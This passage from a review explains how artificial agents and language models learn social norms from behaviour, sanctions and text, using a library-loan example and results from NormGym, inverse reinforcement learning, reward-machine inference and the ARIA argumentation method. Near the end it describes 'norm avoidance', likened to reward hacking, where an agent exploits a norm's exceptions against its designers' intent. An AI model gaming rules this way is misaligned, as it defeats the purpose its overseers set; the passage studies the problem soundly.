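- **New generations:** Six agents had limited lifespans, and a newcomer replaced each one that died. The community kept a prohibition on overharvesting apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It didn't reliably pass on obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, so a newcomer had at most one other agent to learn it from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, and often abandoned a duty halfway through.
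- **No initial norms:** Three learners with no established norms gradually agreed on some, without any punishment. Many of these norms were useless, such as a rule against moving while facing east.

The last result occurs because each agent assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. If one agent tries out a rule, the others treat its behaviour as evidence and start to comply, which gives the first agent more evidence. This helps a group coordinate, but a robot that learns norms this way in a human community could spread one that it had wrongly inferred.

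### Language models as newcomers

A language model can state a norm in ordinary words, so its designers don't have to choose a grammar or list the candidate norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models learn unfamiliar norms. The model controls a newcomer in a small simulated place such as a café. The other agents usually obey a hidden norm, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps, the model has to complete new tasks using its final belief about the norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that the model can't rely on what it already knows. Some depend on history, such as a requirement to visit a certain zone before sitting down.

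The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44 per cent, rising to 90.7 per cent when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The best human participant for each norm succeeded in 88 per cent of cases on average, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how well people usually do. Deep Q-networks trained separately on each norm for a million steps succeeded in at most 12.7 per cent.

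The models improved their beliefs most after breaking the norm themselves, less after seeing another agent break it, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents then made 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted this belief, which a Bayesian learner would have used as evidence, but the model revised the belief only when it received a penalty itself. Training a small model to choose compliant actions and judge other agents' actions raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

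The models were better at ignoring irrelevant habits. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. The distinction was much easier to make than it would be in a real café, because the agents were penalized publicly and immediately for breaking the norm but never for departing from the habit.

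### What each method can learn

The methods that produce explicit rules have different strengths:

| Method | Time | Combining conditions | Effect of an observed violation | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheutz and Little | Order of duties, no deadlines | Sequences | Can turn an obligation into a permission | 437 squares; two full shopping trips |
| Deane and Ray | Current state and action only | "And" and "not"; newer rules outweigh older ones | Prevents that state and action from prompting a new rule | Ten-by-ten grid |
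| Cranefield and colleagues | Next step, or any later step | One trigger and one required or forbidden node | Lowers the odds, or raises them if punished | 1,932 candidates |
| Cranefield and Dhiman | Sequences of earlier moves | Nested conditions and one permission | Lowers the probability of the norm | Five blocks, three zones |
| Oldenburg and Tan | Time limits | Up to three parameters, including roles | Lowers the odds moderately | 68 candidates, up to six agents |

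None of the five methods has learned a norm with both a deadline and a separate exception. Oldenburg and Tan's method has deadlines but no permissions, and Cranefield and Dhiman's has the reverse. None has learned a contrary-to-duty obligation either. Oldenburg and Tan's candidate norms include a duty to punish violators, but no agent punished another in their experiments. The method with the most expressive language was tested in one of the smallest environments, and all five methods learned from simulated agents.

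Representing the library loan requires all of these features. Oldenburg and Tan's language could express the fine if somebody supplied the proposition "late", and the closure could become part of the fine's trigger. But a learner would also need to see what happens in enough cases where a loan is late and the library was closed on its due date. If one loan in ten is late and the library is closed on one due date in twenty, only about one loan in 200 meets both conditions. Seeing ten would take about 2,000 loans, while the experiments on Bayesian norm identification used at most 100 observations in each run.

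## What behaviour leaves undecided, and what other evidence adds

A learner may have to wait a long time to see a late return coincide with a closed library. Other facts about a normative system cannot be learned from behaviour however long the learner waits, because different norms can produce exactly the same behaviour.

### Ten early returns

Suppose ten people each borrow a book on day 1 and return it somewhere between day 3 and day 10. The library's real deadline is day 14. At least five hypotheses fit what they did:

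| Hypothesis | Why everyone returned the book by day 10 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to return books before day 14 | Borrowers leave themselves a margin. | Staff ignore a book that comes back on day 20. |
| A duty to return books before day 11 | Some borrowers use all the time they have. | Staff accept a book on day 12 without comment. |
| A habit | Borrowers visit the library every week anyway. | People make special trips to return books. |
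| A preference | Borrowers have finished the book and want another. | People return books half-read. |
| No norm and no shared motive | It is a coincidence. | The pattern continues over hundreds of loans. |

The behaviour contains no evidence about the fine. Let "late" be true when the due date has passed and the book is still out. It is false on every day of all ten traces, so any formula of the form G(late → ψ) is true of them, whatever ψ is. "A late borrower must pay" and "a late borrower must not pay" therefore fit equally well. The traces also contain no evidence about the exception for a closed library, because it matters only to somebody who is already late.

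A preference for stricter formulas makes this worse. The formula G¬late ("nobody is ever late") implies all three of those rules, so a learner that searches for the strictest formula would choose it without adding a fine. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning temporal formulas, calls learning from good examples alone inherently ill-posed. The remedy it describes is Roy and colleagues' search for the strictest formula within a size limit, which can't recover a duty that nobody has triggered.

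### Four gaps

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a regularity is a norm. The ten borrowers may all be doing what they would have done without one, and observing more borrowers of the same kind won't settle the question.

Permissions raise a similar problem, because even a strong permission appears in the traces only when somebody uses it. The library forbids writing in the margins of the book and allows returning it through the letterbox, but none of the ten did either, so both acts are missing from the traces.

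Secondary duties, such as paying a fine, become visible only after a breach. The more closely a community follows its norms, the less its behaviour shows about how it repairs violations.

Behaviour only puts bounds on a deadline. The latest return that nobody objects to gives a lower bound, and the earliest return that somebody punishes gives an upper one. The ten borrowers give no upper bound. A learner can narrow the range by making an assumption about when people return things. If borrowers picked a day at random from the days allowed, ten returns by day 10 would be about 18 times as likely with a deadline of day 11 as with one of day 14. But people who like to be early would produce the same data under either deadline, so the factor of 18 comes entirely from the assumption.

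### Two rewards for one borrower

Researchers have proved results of this kind about inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy π, the environment and the discount factor γ perfectly. The demonstrator receives a small bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its choices unpredictable, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often.

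Even then, the policy doesn't determine the reward. Choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state. The reward

R(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *v*(*s′*)

makes π optimal, and *v*(*s*) is then the total discounted reward, bonus included, that the demonstrator can expect from state *s*. There is one free number per state, so a hundred states leave a hundred numbers that behaviour doesn't settle.

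A borrower with a book at home illustrates this. Each day the borrower either keeps the book or returns it, and returns it with a probability of 80 per cent. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both of these rewards produce exactly that behaviour:

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the book another day | −1.59 | 0 |
| Returning it | 0 | 0 |
| Each day after the return | 0 | +1.76 |

The first reward looks like a penalty for keeping library property, and the second like the pleasure of an uncluttered shelf. They lead to different behaviour if the borrower becomes less patient. With γ = 0.5, the borrower's daily chance of returning the item is about 82 per cent under the first reward and 66 per cent under the second.

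Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner can recover the reward up to an added constant if it sees optimal behaviour for that reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the case of several experts who share a reward but act in different environments.

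This helps with predicting behaviour, but a learner that recovered the −1.59 exactly still wouldn't know whether it came from a norm or from a private dislike of clutter. The theorem also assumes that a single reward underlies all the observations, whereas each of ten borrowers may have a different one.

### Memory that leaves no trace

The same problem affects the memory states that a norm requires. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) try to recover a reward machine from a demonstrator's behaviour without seeing rewards. Their learner knows how likely the demonstrator is to take each action after every history up to some length. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different memory states. If it acts the same way after both, the learner need not assign them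 different memory states.

The learner can provably find a machine that behaves the same as the true one, given histories of length |S|·*u*², where |S| is the number of environment states and *u* is the largest number of memory states allowed. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a grid of 16 cells, with four memory states, this comes to 256 steps, though in practice histories of six steps were enough.

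A block-stacking task shows how the same behaviour can hide different rewards. The robot should build one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden third. If it succeeds, it keeps receiving a reward of 1. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives a brief reward of 0.2 and then nothing. Nothing the robot does after either ending changes its reward, so it moves blocks at random in both cases. With four memory states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. With three, only one fitted, apart from copies with renamed states, presumably because it no longer distinguished the two endings.

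If a library did nothing about late returns, an observer would face the same difficulty. Late and early borrowers would behave alike afterwards, so a learner biased towards small machines would merge the two cases.

Finding a norm can be hard even when the data determine one. Dell'Anna and colleagues consider traces labelled good or bad according to whether the system met some objective, such as avoiding collisions. They ask whether any obligation or prohibition with a trigger and a deadline is violated on exactly the bad traces, and prove that this question is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in all cases. For prohibitions, their proof translates logic puzzles with true-or-false variables into traces. Each variable's truth value is represented by whether a particular state counts as a deadline, and each clause becomes a good trace that avoids violating the prohibition only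 if one of its states is a deadline. Finding the smallest repair to an existing norm is also NP-complete. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) shows that separating good from bad traces with a temporal formula of limited size is similarly hard. These results concern computing time, so a faster computer helps with them, but not with the ten borrowers.

### When a newcomer can recognise the norms

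A newcomer may have a shortlist of possible normative systems and only need to find out which one is in force. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this situation for a newcomer who sees only part of what happens. The systems are dynamic, meaning that what each one forbids depends on its own memory states.

In their example, consumers keep requesting goods from producers. Each producer serves the consumers in a fixed rotation under one system, and serves whoever has waited longest under the other. Suppose one producer makes a single item at a time and every consumer always wants it. Each consumer asks again as soon as it has been served, so the queue settles into the same order as the rotation. The newcomer will see the same sequence under both systems, no matter how long it watches.

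The newcomer can tell a queue from a rotation if it can also cancel its request and ask again. In a queue it loses its place and other consumers are served before it, while in a rotation its turn comes as before. A newcomer that only waits still cannot tell them apart. But if the rotation skips every second consumer, any newcomer will eventually be able to.

Huang and colleagues separate two questions. The first is whether every sufficiently long run reveals the system, whatever the newcomer does. A program can answer this in polynomial time by looking for a pair of endless runs, one under each system, that look the same to the newcomer. The second is whether at least one run would reveal the system, so that a clever newcomer could find out. Surprisingly, this weaker guarantee is harder to check. The problem is PSPACE-complete because the program has to keep track of every run that the observations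 so far leave possible.

The paper treats norms as hard constraints that nobody can break, and leaves violable norms to future work. With violable norms, a single event that broke a system's norms would no longer rule that system out, so recognition would become probabilistic.

### Sanctions, apologies and effort

Sanctions are the most direct evidence that a regularity is a norm. If a librarian fines a borrower on day 15, a learner finds out that the library objects to late returns, that a late borrower owes money, and that the deadline is no later than day 15.

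An observer can still misread a sanction. The librarian may be annoyed about noise rather than the late return, and a payment at the desk could be the price of a longer loan rather than a fine. An apology helps distinguish a fine from a price. People don't normally apologise for paying a price, so a borrower who says sorry while paying is treating the late return as a breach. An apology can also reveal a norm that nobody enforces. Somebody who apologises for a wet book when the librarian hasn't noticed probably accepts a duty to keep it dry.

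Neither kind of evidence is available where everybody complies. Alcaraz reviews about 35 methods for extracting norms from data and finds that those relying on observation are safe but may miss prohibitions for this reason, while methods that learn by trial and error find prohibitions by breaking them. Some methods look for indirect signs, such as an unusually rare action, a step missing from an otherwise familiar sequence, or a plan that includes extra steps to avoid something.

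An action is stronger evidence of a norm when people would otherwise be unlikely to take it. Suppose people choose between two options with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values, as Oldenburg and Tan's learner assumes, and a norm adds 1 to the value of returning a book today. On a fine day, returning the book and staying at home are equally attractive without the norm. The norm raises the chance of a return from 50 to 73 per cent, so observing a return multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 1.5. In a storm that lowers the value of going out by 3, the norm raises the chance from 4.7 to 11.9 per cent, and a return multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Ten returns multiply the odds by about 45 in fine weather and by roughly 10,000 in storms.

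The calculation depends on knowing how burdensome the trip is for the borrower, and it would fail for someone who loves storms. The borrower may also make the effort because of a private commitment, so effort is stronger evidence against laziness or convenience as explanations than it is for a community's norm.

### Changed circumstances and direct questions

Habits, preferences and duties often lead to the same act in ordinary conditions but different acts in unusual ones. If a library extends its loans from 14 days to 21 and people start returning books a week later, the deadline was influencing them. If the weekly market moves to Thursday and people start returning their books that day instead, habit is the better explanation.

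*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns this idea into a procedure in which the learner chooses a sequence of environments and watches the demonstrator act optimally in each. The rewards consistent with one observed policy are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear constraints, so each new environment can only narrow the range of possible rewards. An observer of a real library usually can't rearrange it, but can watch how people behave when holidays, strikes or snow change the conditions.

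Changing the conditions reveals a duty only if somebody then triggers it. The easiest way to learn about the fine is to ask, "What happens if I bring this back late?" Nobody has to break the rule, and the question can also uncover exceptions. Questions help with permissions too, because someone can answer "May I use the letterbox?" even if nobody has ever used it. In some of the methods that Alcaraz reviews, agents confirm a candidate norm with their peers, which helps to separate a personal rule from one that the group shares.

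People's answers can also be wrong or incomplete. People may describe the official rule when everyone follows a laxer one, and they rarely remember every exception. The questioner also has to suspect an exception before asking about it. Even a robot that copied the borrowers perfectly might have the wrong norms for a robot. Alcaraz cites a study showing that people don't expect humans and artificial agents to meet the same moral standards.

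### Conditions missing from the vocabulary

None of this evidence helps if the learner cannot describe what matters, because it can combine only the propositions that its labelling function supplies. A learner without the proposition "dry" may not detect that anything is missing. It may find a substitute for the keep-dry clause, such as "don't carry a library book when it is raining". That formula would fit the behaviour of careful borrowers fairly well, but it would not prohibit taking a book into the bath.

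In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) have a program learn the propositions and the memory states together, without seeing any labels or rewards. As in their earlier work, the program looks for pairs of histories after which the expert behaves differently in the same state. A solver for propositional logic then searches for a label for every state, together with rules for moving between memory states, so that the two histories in each pair end in different memory states.

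In one test, a robot on a four-by-four grid carried goods from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. Using histories of up to nine steps, the program gave the pickup cell, the drop-off cell and the dangerous area one label each, and gave all the other cells a fourth. It found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of the labels and memory states. The program identified the dangerous cells as a condition without being given the concept of danger, although it represented them only as a numbered group.

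The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. On a patrol task of the same size, nine steps produced 414 million informative pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore added queries:

1. Start from short histories and collect many of the solutions that fit them.
2. Find pairs of longer histories that about half of these solutions send to the same memory state and half to different ones.
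3. Look up how the expert behaves after each history in the pair.
4. If the behaviour differs, discard every solution that sent the two histories to the same memory state.
5. Repeat with histories one step longer.

If the expert behaves the same way after two histories, the program can't discard anything, because different memory states may lead to the same behaviour. With queries, the program needed about 292,000 pairs and 0.15 gigabytes, and took an hour instead of two. When it compared 200 candidate solutions at a time, it reached the correct answer by a history length of 13 in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials. With random queries, an average of 378 candidates remained at that length.

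This is progress on the vocabulary problem, but in a very favourable setting. The program can look up the expert's exact probability of every action after any history, while a human demonstrator would have to answer thousands of strange hypothetical questions to provide the same information. Each cell also gets only one label, so a state that is both "dry" and "due" needs a label for the combination. The program can only sort states that it already distinguishes. If its record of a book contains the location but not the moisture, no grouping of the records will produce "dry". Alcaraz describes extracting symbols from continuous environments as a long-term problem for artificial intelligence.

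### Learning when a norm applies

A less ambitious approach is to let people supply the norm and the conditions, and to learn only when the norm applies. Alcaraz's thesis presents a pipeline for this, named after Pinocchio, in which a set of advisers acts as the conscience of a reinforcement learning agent, as the cricket does for the puppet. The advisers represent different stakeholders, such as the user, the law and the manufacturer.

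Each adviser decides whether a norm applies by weighing arguments that attack one another. In the library, "the book is late" is a reason for the fine, "the library was closed" attacks that reason, and "there was a return box" attacks the argument from closure. An argument stands if every argument that attacks it is defeated by one that stands. This gives the same verdicts as the defeasible rules for the fine and its exceptions.

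Writing such graphs by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm called ARIA that learns them from labelled cases. Each case lists some attributes and whether a certain decision followed. The search starts with a graph that contains only the decision and adds one attack at a time. It favours graphs that make fewer mistakes and, among graphs that make the same number, those with fewer attacks.

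ARIA averaged 91.5 per cent accuracy on six standard datasets, compared with 89.5 for a support vector machine, a common method whose decisions are harder to explain. ARIA's lead comes from a single dataset on heart disease, where it scored 79.3 per cent and the support vector machine scored 57.8. On the other five, the support vector machine averaged about 96 per cent and ARIA about 94. ARIA therefore produced a readable graph with little loss of accuracy, but the datasets cover subjects such as wine, flowers and medical diagnoses, so they are weak evidence about norms.

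A further test, closer to the subject, used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. ARIA reached 98.4 per cent accuracy, or roughly one error in 60 test cases. A variant that also allows arguments to support each other was equally accurate on the same test data.

The two graphs treat exceptions differently, though. In one scenario, the car can spare either two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally. Both graphs favour the two. In the first graph, this verdict depends on their crossing legally and on the number of children being the same either way, so a difference in the number of children could change the verdict. In the second, nothing can override the fact that they were crossing legally. Comparing the graphs' accuracy can't settle which one represents the norm correctly.

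Each of ARIA's cases describes a single moment, so it can learn that a closure cancels a fine, but not that a fine is due by the end of the month unless someone supplies a proposition for the deadline. It also cannot yet detect when its data mix two groups with different views of the same norm.

An agent that knows the exceptions to a norm can exploit them. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward in a way its designers never intended. For example, a library borrower who wants a longer loan could wait to borrow until the due date would fall on a day the library is closed. The borrower would owe no fine, but the library surely didn't intend the exception to be used this way. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance but acknowledges that no existing method guarantees its absence.

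### Norms in words

Written and spoken rules can fill all four gaps. The library's terms state the deadline, the fine and the exception before anybody is late. Rules also supply vocabulary, since a learner that reads "keep the book dry" can infer that it needs a way to detect wet books. Telling a learner the norm can help far more than letting it watch others follow it. In the *NormGym* tests, stating the norm roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate.

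A formal agent still needs someone or something to translate the sentence into logic, and ordinary words don't always mean what the similar-looking operator means. Take "the borrower must keep the book dry until it is back". A literal translation uses the "until" operator:

G(borrow → (dry U back))

The formula used for this clause so far, G(borrow → (back R dry)), differs from the literal translation in two situations. If a borrower keeps the book dry but never returns it, the formula is true and the literal translation is false. If the book first gets wet on the day it comes back, the formula is false and the literal translation is true. Careful borrowers satisfy both, so their behaviour won't expose a bad translation. Showing library staff two short traces and asking which borrower broke the rule would expose it.

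Before norms can be translated, they must be found in a text. Alcaraz's review covers programs that extract them from contracts, laws and online discussions. One older tool found 74 per cent of the norms in software bug reports, and 73 per cent of what it extracted was correct. Contracts are easier because they follow a standard structure and use recognisable keywords.

Language models can also mistake a sentence for an obligation because it contains a word such as "must". In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked models whether 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation were "deontic", with and without an added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o answered yes for 2 per cent of the sentences without the added words and 98 per cent with them. Adding a negated form such as "must not" had the same effect. Averaged over the models, "must" produced the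 most yes answers (86 per cent) and "have to" the fewest (64 per cent).

People also respond to these words, but less strongly than GPT-4o does. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the obligation in the everyday sentences at 1.90 without the added words and 3.33 with them. GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

Some of this effect probably comes from how the question was worded, since linguists could reasonably call any sentence with "must" deontic. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o's positive answers for the everyday sentences fell to nearly zero, with or without the added words. Several other models still showed the bias. The added words also made little difference when models judged whether a duty still binds somebody who can't fulfil it.

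The models also made the opposite error. In a second set of sentences, which did involve duties, GPT-4o recognised the duty in only 6 per cent when the modal words were missing. An example is a father saying that he updates his children's emergency contact details at school. The sentence reports an act without stating the duty behind it, so a literal reader might also see no duty in it. But many everyday norms appear in this form, and a program that extracts norms by looking for "must" would miss them.

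A better prompt removed much of the bias. Park and colleagues gave the models two examples of obligations and two of sentences that only sound like them, and asked for an explanation with each answer. On average, the models then wrongly labelled 28 per cent of everyday sentences as obligations, down from 88 per cent, and still recognised about 95 per cent of the real obligations. All the models dated from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The underlying ambiguity remains, because English uses the same words for rules, advice and advertising.

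Behaviour can also help check candidate norms extracted from text. A program might extract two obligations from a notice in the library that reads "Visitors should return books on time and should try our new café". After a week of observing the desk, it would have seen staff charge people for late books, but nobody apologise for not trying the café. This would suggest that only the first is an obligation.
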